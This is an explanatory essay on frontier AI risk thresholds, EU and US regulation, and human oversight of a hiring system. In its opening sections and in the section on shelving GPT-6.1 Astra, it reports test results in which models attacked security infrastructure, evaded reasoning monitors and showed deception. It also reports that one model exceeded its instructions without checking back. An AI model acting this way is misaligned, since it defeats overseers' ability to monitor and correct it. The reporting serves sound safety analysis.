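The safeguards required a separate assessment. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and deliberately left openings for them to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of these tests and Astra in none.

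Other layers of protection, such as automatic filters, have to stop the harmful requests that Astra does not refuse. These layers add less protection if they tend to miss the same cases, as with the ranking system's automatic check and its recruiters. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but published no estimate of the remaining risk.

One of the layers, OpenAI's monitoring of the reasoning that a model writes down while it works, had also become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions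 less often overall. The company therefore had to weigh Astra's better behaviour against the greater difficulty of checking it, and the wording of the threshold does not specify how.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to the public. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. A company that signs up to it must consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks its model could pose, and describe scenarios in which each risk might lead to harm.

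The company then sets acceptance criteria. For each of the four compulsory risks, these normally include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must explain why the risk is acceptable under its criteria, and it may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The company chooses how much risk is acceptable, as under Article 9 for high-risk products, but the Commission can challenge its choice.

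The criteria must include a safety margin, because a model may improve after the tests, the tests may not reveal all its abilities, and safeguards may work less well than expected. Suppose a developer believes that a model becomes dangerous once it can solve 60 of 100 test tasks. The developer might then require the stronger safeguards once the model can solve 40. OpenAI allows for the same uncertainty without using a number, by treating a model as over the threshold when the company cannot rule this out.

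The tiers are least developed for the harms that are hardest to test. OpenAI sets out tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for harmful manipulation, and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The company argues that monitoring a model after release protects against manipulation better than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model, but it means that the company decides whether to release a model with little evidence about the risk of manipulation.

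Commitment 8 of the Code deals with who inside the company is responsible for these judgments. Its four responsibilities might be divided as follows.

| Responsibility | Work | Typical holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks from day to day and respond to serious incidents | The executives in charge of research and products |
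| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and check their work | A chief risk officer who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | Internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The separation matters because the head of a product team has a reason to want the product released. The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 focuses on this division of responsibilities, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. The report also covers the duty to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. Without computing power, for example, a risk officer could not repeat a test with a doubtful result.

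OpenAI's framework, which also serves as its public summary for the Code, assigns oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It does not specify who holds the other three responsibilities, although the full version that the Code requires may.

Following the Code brings no presumption of conformity because the Code is not a harmonised standard. Until such a standard is available, the AI Act lets providers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance to the Commission, which has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested a standard for these models by October 2026.

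An early standard might not have helped much, since OpenAI changed its own practice several times in August 2026 alone. A committee that took three years to finish a document on quality management could easily have standardized a test that no longer suited newer models.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk partly by the scale of harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

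The developer must explain in the framework how it sets its thresholds, tests models against them, chooses safeguards and reviews all this before deployment. The framework must also cover risks from using a model inside the company. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The penalty for each violation can reach $1 million.

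SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it doesn't name a standard or require developers to conform to one. OpenAI writes that its approach is "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework. This is not a claim of conformity, so an inspector would have little to check. Even full conformity would not settle which cyber abilities are too dangerous, because both documents let the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable.

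New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act, too, applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. Its deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. A developer subject to both laws will probably organise its incident reporting around New York's deadline. Illinois's SB 315 will add independent audits.

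Neither California nor New York sets a capability level above which a developer must stop. Their laws require companies to publish their own rules, and California also requires companies to follow them. A developer with vague thresholds risks less under these laws than one with precise thresholds, because vague promises are harder to break. Publication reduces that advantage only if customers, researchers or officials compare the frameworks and object to the weak ones.

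### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). After the Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model as planned.

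Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company's newest model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful when a program keeps failing and the model tries another repair, but dangerous when the obstacle is a security restriction.

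The public record shows that internal tests affected a release and what kinds of behaviour caused concern. The reported statements omit the test scores, the passing score and the name of the person who made the decision. They also do not establish whether OpenAI acted under one of its published frameworks. An outsider cannot tell whether "the bar" was a fixed standard that the model narrowly missed or a term managers used for their own unease.

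The case does not fit neatly into a system of capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, because Jain described faults in how the model tends to behave. The two are connected, however, since OpenAI had written that a model with Critical cyber abilities needs "a very high standard for alignment", meaning that it must reliably behave as intended. If the company also considered GPT-6.1 Astra Critical, the decision would follow from the framework, because the model lacked a safeguard that its abilities required. This explanation is plausible, but Jain's reported remarks do not confirm it.

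On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI wants developers to prepare safety documentation before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It regards full safety cases as a long-term goal because new abilities are hard to predict. A published safety case for GPT-6.1 Astra would have let outsiders see which claim about the model had failed. OpenAI did release a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026).

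### Companies as authors and judges of their own limits

Critics object that a company writes its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and can change them when they become inconvenient. OpenAI's conduct gives the objection some support. On 18 August, eleven days after finding that Astra might be Critical, the company announced that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026) reported the planned revision in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

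The changes OpenAI described would mostly tighten the rules, for example by extending safeguards across training, so this revision is poor evidence that companies loosen limits to suit themselves, though they have the power to do so. Since April 2025, the *Preparedness Framework* has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. A second company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's adjustment to justify its own.

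Defenders of company frameworks can point out that OpenAI paused training, withheld a model it had planned to sell and accepted monitoring that uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A framework that was only for show would probably not have led to such sacrifices. However, OpenAI made them within about three months of a very public security failure, when it had unusually strong reasons to be careful. They are weaker evidence of how a company would act in a quiet year with a competitor close behind.

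Companies no longer have complete freedom over their risk thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. In the EU, the Commission can question a provider's acceptance criteria. Outside experts can also examine a company's reasoning, as the evaluation organisation METR did with Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. These checks make it harder for a company to abandon a threshold quietly, but they do less to correct one that was too lenient from the start.

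When the first frameworks appeared in 2023, outsiders probably also knew too little to write good thresholds. That is a less convincing reason for leaving thresholds to companies now that several developers face similar risks and reach different conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough not to slow down. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but outsiders could not compare their claims because there was no common threshold or test.

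OpenAI has called for industry-led standards and compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The company argues that a developer that holds back alone may lose ground to competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a later proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each agreed limit, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open where the limit would lie and how a developer would pass the check, and a standard would have to settle both before an auditor could use it.

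### People at the point of release

The recruiter in the hiring example oversees individual marks, but nobody can oversee each answer from a model that produces millions a day. People therefore oversee such a model mainly by deciding whether to train, use or release it. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

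Public release is only the last of these decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes between research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. The earlier stages matter because a model with strong cyber abilities could do damage from inside the company before any customer has used it. For Astra, the OpenAI overview describes an evaluation that could block even internal use. Once a model is in use, most monitoring is automatic, and people step in when a monitor raises an alarm.

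A mistaken decision to release a model could expose all its users, and many other people, to the same flaw, whereas if the recruiter overlooks an error, one applicant loses a chance at a job. A release committee's judgment is also much harder to assess. The recruiter judges 800 rejections a month, enough to calculate how many errors she misses. The committee makes only a few major decisions a year, and if it holds a model back, nobody learns what harm the model would have done.

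The committee also depends on tests that other people designed and summarised. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, to explain the limits of its alignment tests more fully. The company added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs that warning, and the failures the tests found, before making the decision.

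## What a human oversight requirement demands

For high-risk systems such as the ranking tool, the AI Act requires human oversight while the system is in use, when someone may still be able to correct individual results. A committee that decides whether to release a language model, by contrast, judges the product as a whole. Employing a person to monitor a system in use does not provide oversight if that person lacks the knowledge or power to correct its results.

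*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. A recruiter who opens all 800 rejected applications but corrects only two of the 40 errors has therefore provided little effective oversight.

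Intervening takes both understanding and control. A recruiter, for example, must be able to tell which rankings or marks are wrong and have the power to change them.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails, for example when it cannot read a scanned CV. In error detection, the person finds inadequate results and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects the bad results and keeps the good ones, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. Synergy matters because a person can correct every bad result while also overriding many good ones. A recruiter who changed every "reject" to "advance" would send all 40 deserving applicants in the invented month to interviews, along with 760 unsuitable ones.

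### Four roles that are easy to confuse

People can be involved in a decision in several ways. A simple way to distinguish these roles is to ask what happens if the person is absent.

| Role | In the example | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-maker | A recruiter reads the applications and chooses, using the ranking as one source of information. | Nobody advances and nobody receives a rejection. |
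| Approver | A recruiter has to confirm each mark before it takes effect. | The marks wait. |
| Monitor who can step in | A recruiter can change marks until Friday, when the letters go out automatically. | All 800 rejection letters go out. |
| Appeal reviewer | A manager rereads the file of an applicant who complains. | The rejection stands. |

Baum and Laux (2026) base their classification on this kind of test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call a person's role constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without that person, and corrective if the process runs by default but the person can prevent or change the result. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch. They use these definitions for "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" respectively, terms that other writers use loosely.

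On this account, the decision-maker and the approver are both gates. A mandatory sign-off is still a gate even if the person signs everything without reading it. The recruiter in the running example is a switch, because the letters go out unless she steps in. The supermarket chain could make her a gate by changing one setting so that letters wait for her confirmation. Nothing else on her screen would need to change.

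The timing of a check also affects whom it can help. A weekly check before the letters go out can still protect the applicants in that batch, while a monthly check of letters already sent can only improve later decisions, for example by prompting the software company to retrain the model. Baum and Laux also describe an anticipatory form of control, in which a person sets limits in advance and revises them with experience. For example, the chain might decide that the system may never reject someone who meets every listed requirement. An appeal is a poor substitute for oversight because it usually comes after the harm and depends on the applicant complaining, although many similar appeals can reveal a flaw.

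More controversially, Baum and Laux hold that human oversight is always corrective. An approver is part of the process and so has trouble judging it from outside. The same person can both approve decisions and oversee them, but the two jobs can conflict. A recruiter who must fill 50 vacancies by Christmas has little reason to slow down and question the ranking. Baum and Laux propose having an independent person review the overall pattern of decisions, and designing the system to show the recruiter where her judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

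The distinction shows inspectors what to look for, though the terminology may not prevail and a gate can clearly reduce risk. Approvers tend to fail by approving everything, so an inspector should check whether they ever refuse. A monitor can fail by not looking, which may leave no trace in the logs.

### Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* judgment

EU law regulated automated decisions before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

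Companies can try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of an automated process. In 2023, the Court of Justice limited one version of this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

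The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could extend to a "reject" mark that recruiters nearly always follow. The share of marks that people follow is weak evidence by itself, because people should follow most of the marks from a fairly accurate system. In the invented month, the recruiter followed 798 of the 800 marks, or 99.75 per cent, while a perfect recruiter would have followed 760, or 95 per cent.

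Article 14 of the AI Act sets design requirements for providers, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR gives a right to the person affected by a decision. If a human really makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply, but a high-risk system remains high-risk under the AI Act.

Baum and Laux argue that a good corrective role under Article 14 may protect people better than the sign-off that Article 22 seems to invite, since under Article 22's wording it matters only whether a human took part. They are right about the wording, but the gap is narrower in practice because European data protection authorities have long held that token involvement does not count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In June 2026 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board were still preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together, according to IAPP's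 *A view from Brussels* (2026).

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 14, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. The general duty in its first paragraph is to design systems, including their interfaces, so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. A second AI system that checks the first may therefore help the recruiter but cannot replace her.

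The second paragraph sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That aim covers foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, so the software company might leave out any button that confirms all 800 rejections at once.

Under the third paragraph, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A ranking system that sends letters within the hour needs more oversight than one that holds them until Friday. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider must identify the measures in either case, so a contract clause making the deployer responsible for oversight would not be enough. The paragraph is less clear on whether a provider may leave a measure to the deployer when it could have built it in. Article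 9 gives priority to safer design, which suggests that it should not.

The fourth paragraph lists five abilities that the provider must give the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems | The instructions warn that the system is unreliable for applicants with career gaps, and a chart shows rejection rates by month. |
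| Remain aware of automation bias | Training explains that people tend to accept a mark once they have seen it. |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains what "reject" means and which factors lowered the score. |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can change a mark, or fill one vacancy without the ranking. |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A stop button also holds back every letter that has not gone out. |

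A single word in a system's output can mislead the person reading it. If a hiring system always advances the 200 highest-scoring applicants, "reject" may mean only that 200 people scored higher. A recruiter who takes it to mean "unsuitable" will look for faults in the application and will probably find some. The label "not in the top 200" would be more accurate.

Article 14 of the Act requires only that the provider enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) suggests a stronger requirement, listing "prevention of automation bias" among the things that oversight must ensure. The Act's limit is sensible because a software company cannot control how a recruiter thinks, but a recruiter who knows about the bias can still have it.

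A stop button may also fail to protect people. If the recruiter stops the ranking software but a separate mail program keeps sending the letters, the applicants are no safer. Switching off a medical device such as an insulin pump may itself be dangerous, which is why the Act requires a stop "in a safe state".

The paragraph requires the provider to enable overseers but does not require the overseers to succeed. Whether people with these abilities find errors is an empirical question.

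### Two people for biometric identification

The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. For example, cameras at a stadium might match a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, in a country where this is lawful. The stadium may not act on the match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

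In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a gate inside an article on oversight, because nothing may happen until two people agree. It is hard to reconcile with the view that oversight is always corrective, unless one treats the gate as a safeguard added to oversight. The words "in addition" in the paragraph give some support to that reading.

The word "separately" is important because the second confirmation adds little if the second guard sees that the first has already confirmed the match.

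The two-person rule applies in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Legislators can therefore drop the second check in the fields where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The usual justification is speed, which is convincing for a police officer chasing a suspect but much less so for an asylum office that takes months over a case. The rest of Article 14 still applies in both situations.

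### The deployer's duties under Article 26

Article 26, rather than Article 14, makes the deployer responsible for providing a competent overseer. The supermarket chain must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as VDE summarises. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations complete guide*, published on a compliance website, also lists the necessary support, which comes from the same paragraph. Of these terms, "support" comes closest to requiring enough time.

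The chain can decide how to organise its own staff and resources for the oversight measures the provider has indicated. It must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For example, it should not feed applications for office jobs into a system built for shop-floor jobs. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if a serious risk appears.

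The two articles depend on each other. If the software company's instructions say only that "a qualified person should review the results", the chain can follow them and still learn almost nothing about how to oversee the system. If the instructions are excellent but the chain gives the task to an untrained temporary worker, the software company may have complied with Article 14 while the chain has breached Article 26. A wrongly rejected applicant suffers the same harm in both cases.

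### The draft European standard

JTC 21 originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one standard, prEN 18229-1, and VDE still described it that way in February 2026. By late May the committee had split the work. Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now covers only logging, and human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3.

Germany's standards body, DIN, published the English text of the new draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft contains requirements and guidance for every sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The software company will therefore find no rules specific to hiring, and the supermarket chain is not part of the main audience.

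The draft's table of contents, which DIN published, shows how JTC 21 has divided the legal goal into smaller subjects. It starts from risk management, and the provider's first subjects are identifying risk scenarios and then a "reaction timeframe". For the ranking system, this would presumably be the time between a wrong mark and the letter. If marks appear on Monday and letters go out on Friday, the recruiter has four days, which is plenty for one file but may not be enough for 800.

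Other clauses in this part cover the review of oversight assignments, systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene, and "overload and conflict". Overseers could be overloaded in a busy month such as December. Conflict might arise when a recruiter's hiring targets interfere with her oversight duties, or when two overseers disagree about a mark.

The draft then sorts oversight measures into three categories, which might look like this in the example:

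- **Retrospective review:** the recruiter rereads a sample of last month's rejections.
- **Alert-triggered intervention:** the system alerts her when it rejects someone who meets every listed requirement.
- **Continuous monitoring:** she watches the marks as they appear and can step in at any time.

Continuous monitoring is better suited to a machine that can injure someone within seconds than to monthly hiring. Alerts save the most time, but the recruiter will tend to overlook errors that trigger no alert. Retrospective review can find those errors, but usually too late to help the applicants affected. The ranking system would probably need both alerts and retrospective review, with some reviews done before the letters go out.

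A separate group of clauses, including one titled "limitations on residual risk", covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. The title suggests that JTC 21 wants to limit how much risk a provider can pass to its customers in this way. If the final clause does so, it could matter more to job applicants than any rule about buttons, because the software company could no longer rely on a recruiter to correct a flaw that it could have removed.

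The draft also has functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. Article 14 lists the first three in a single phrase, but they need different features, so a provider that offers only an override button has covered just one of them. To disregard a mark, the recruiter needs a way to judge the application without it, perhaps by hiding the mark. Overriding means replacing "reject" with "advance" before the letter goes out. Reversing means withdrawing a letter already sent and inviting the applicant after all, which is impossible once someone else has the job.

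The two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing, begin on the same page. The clauses on remote biometric identification span three pages and include ways to keep reviewers independent of each other and technical means to block unreviewed results. Length is a poor measure of strictness, but the Act's biometric rule is also more precise, which makes it easier to turn into clauses.

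### International guidance and the Spanish guide

ISO and IEC are writing ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It covers human control and monitoring of AI systems throughout their life cycle, for organisations of every type. It is broader in scope than Article 14, which concerns the period of use. The document extends ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification on how people can control automated systems.

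Work on ISO/IEC 42105 began in August 2023, and a 12-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025. It was still at the draft stage at the end of May 2026. Because it is guidance, it would not give the software company a certificate or a presumption of conformity. It might be more useful to the supermarket chain, which has fewer documents written for it.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 to help companies until the European standards are ready. The guide is more concrete than the Act. It recommends that the system record the action it proposed and the one the person finally took, and that training end with an assessment of what people have learned. It also suggests a mode that deliberately produces errors in a test environment to see whether overseers notice them.

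For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when the volume is high. In one of its examples, a system proposes amounts of social aid, and an official has to validate the amount for each family. The guide advises against oversight "on the loop", in which the system acts first and a person may reverse the action later. The agency is concerned that harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to undo.

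This seems to contradict Baum and Laux, who see more promise in the corrective role. Part of the disagreement is over what "on the loop" means. Baum and Laux also use the term for someone who can step in before a result takes effect, so holding the letters until Friday would meet much of AESIA's concern without requiring 800 approvals. The rest is about which failure is worse. With mandatory approval, no letters go out if the recruiter is ill, but she may stop reading after the two-hundredth file. A corrective role lets her concentrate on doubtful cases, but mistakes go through if she is absent. Rejection letters can usually wait a week, so it would be sensible to hold them until someone has done a focused review.

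### Twenty seconds per file

If the chain gives the recruiter 20 seconds for each rejected application (the figures in this case are invented), reviewing 800 applications takes just under four and a half hours. At three minutes each, it would take 40 hours.

The software company may have done everything Article 14 requires. The recruiter has the screen, the training and the power to change any mark. In theory she can exercise the five abilities, but 20 seconds is hardly enough time to compare an employment history with the factors behind the score. Article 14 sets no minimum time, so an authority would probably look first at Article 26 and ask whether the chain had given her the necessary support and followed the instructions for use. If the instructions called for three minutes, the breach would be fairly clear. If they gave no time, the authority might also ask why the software company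 had failed to foresee the problem.

A recruiter can check in twenty seconds whether a forklift driver has a licence. Judging whether five years at home should count against someone takes longer, and the recruiter is there to catch mistakes in that sort of judgement.

The chain could use the same hours differently. The system could flag 80 of the rejections as doubtful, and the recruiter could spend three minutes on each. That takes four hours and leaves time for eight unflagged files, chosen at random. Suppose the flags cover 30 of the 40 wrongful rejections. She now has a fair chance of finding those 30, but the other ten are among the 720 unflagged files. At eight random files a month, she would come across roughly one such error a year. The chain would need a much larger random sample to show that the flags were missing anything, so it would have to pay for more hours or accept not knowing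 whether they were.

### An override that needs a manager

In another supermarket, the recruiter has plenty of time and can change any mark, but she has to justify each change to her manager. There are good reasons for this rule. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases. A recruiter could, for example, change marks to favor her friends. Written reasons also help the software company find out what its model gets wrong.

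The recruiter has the power to override only if the change applies at once and the manager reads the reason later. If the manager has to agree first, the recruiter can only make a recommendation, and the manager holds the authority that Article 26 requires. The chain would then have to make sure that the manager, too, is competent and trained to judge the applications. It would also have to hold the rejection letter until the manager answers, since otherwise a slow answer would confirm the rejection by default.

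Even a rule that only requires an explanation can discourage corrections. If each explanation takes ten minutes, the recruiter would spend six hours and 40 minutes correcting all 40 wrongful rejections, time she could save by leaving them alone. She may also worry that frequent changes will make her look difficult. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the output "in any particular situation", which is hard to reconcile with a manager making it known that five changes a month are enough.

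The chain could keep the benefits of the rule by applying it in both directions. The recruiter would choose a short reason from a list whenever she changed a mark, and the change would take effect immediately. Each month the manager would reread a random sample of both changed and unchanged marks and ask the recruiter about them.

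## Whether human overseers catch errors

The manager's monthly sample might show that the recruiter corrects most of the wrong marks, or that she does more harm than good. Oversight requirements reduce harm only if the overseer notices that an output may be wrong, judges correctly whether it is, and is free to change it. Her changes must also prevent more harm than they cause, since she can also make correct outputs wrong.

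Lawmakers have rarely checked whether people can oversee algorithms effectively. In 2022, the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) recounts his finding that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption: that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". Green's larger worry was that a promise of oversight lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the results.

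### Automation bias and its causes

According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, psychologists mainly regard automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, as a problem of attention. Its known causes include tiredness, heavy workloads, complex tasks, poor training and the way a screen presents information. Whether the user is accountable for the result also matters.

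Time pressure makes people more likely to accept a system's output. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites aviation research in which people tended not to look for contrary evidence once a computer had offered a solution. A reviewer can accept a system's "reject" mark on an application in a second, but contradicting it means searching the application for something the system missed. People also defer to a system that handles specialised data, because they feel unqualified to question it.

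A system that is usually right gives people little reason to keep checking it. In the invented month described earlier, the recruiter opens 19 correctly rejected applications for every wrongful rejection. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua called this loss of attention "falling asleep at the wheel", and his experiment suggests that it affects skilled people too. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that his more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when they received higher-quality AI.

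Wrong suggestions from AI systems can also mislead doctors. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a system's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, a tendency called algorithm aversion. An overseer who distrusts the ranking system may catch more of its errors, but she will also overturn more of its correct marks.

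### Hits, false alarms and the break-even point

Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker proposed in 2024 treating oversight as a signal detection problem, like the one a radar operator faces when deciding whether a blip is an aircraft. For the recruiter, the signal is a wrong mark. Her hit rate is the share of wrong marks she overturns, and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct marks she overturns.

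Suppose that 50 of the system's 1,000 marks are wrong: 40 of the 800 "reject" marks, as before, and 10 of the 200 "advance" marks. The recruiter now reviews all 1,000 and overturns 60 per cent of the wrong marks and 10 per cent of the correct ones (these figures are also invented).

| | System alone | After her review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deserving applicants rejected | 40 | 16 missed + 19 added = 35 |
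| Unsuitable applicants advanced | 10 | 4 missed + 76 added = 80 |
| All errors | 50 | 20 missed + 95 added = 115 |

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 marks, of which 50 are wrong. If she corrects 60 per cent of the wrong marks and wrongly changes 10 per cent of the correct ones, she repairs 30 errors and creates 95, so the total rises from 50 to 115. She creates more errors than she repairs because there are 19 times as many correct marks as wrong ones.

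Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. Review reduces the number of errors only if the repaired errors outnumber the new ones:

*H* × *p* > *F* × (1 − *p*), or *F* < *H* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

In the example, the limit is 0.6 × 50 / 950, or about 3.2 per cent. If the recruiter overturns more than about 30 of the 950 correct marks, the supermarket chain would make fewer mistakes without her.

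The limit becomes stricter as the system improves. For a reviewer who always catches 60 per cent of the errors, it changes as follows.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Highest false-alarm rate at which review still helps |
| --- | --- |
| 200 | 15% |
| 50 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.6% |

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but they rarely are. If leaving a wrong output in place does *k* times as much harm as overturning a correct one, the limit on false alarms is *k* times as high. If *k* is 10, the recruiter could overturn up to about 32 per cent of the correct marks and still do more good than harm.

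In hiring, though, the harm from an error depends mainly on what happens to the applicant. A deserving applicant who is turned away loses a chance at a job, whoever made the mistake, while advancing an unsuitable one wastes one of the chain's interviews. The recruiter's review reduces wrongful rejections overall only from 40 to 35 and leads to 70 more wasted interviews. The review is worthwhile only if a wrongful rejection is more than 14 times as bad as a wasted interview.

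She would do better to review only the "reject" marks. That would save 24 deserving applicants from rejection but add 76 wasted interviews, so a wrongful rejection would need to be only a little over three times as bad as a wasted interview to justify the review. Many people would accept that trade-off. An employer with room for only 200 interviews might not, because each unsuitable applicant could then take a deserving one's place.

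### Telling errors apart, and deciding when to act

A hit rate depends both on how well a reviewer can recognise errors and on how readily she acts. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, who build on the work of Langer, Baum and Schlicker, measure the two separately. Sensitivity is the ability to tell a signal from its absence. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person needs before acting. Both come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, where *Z* converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve:

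sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

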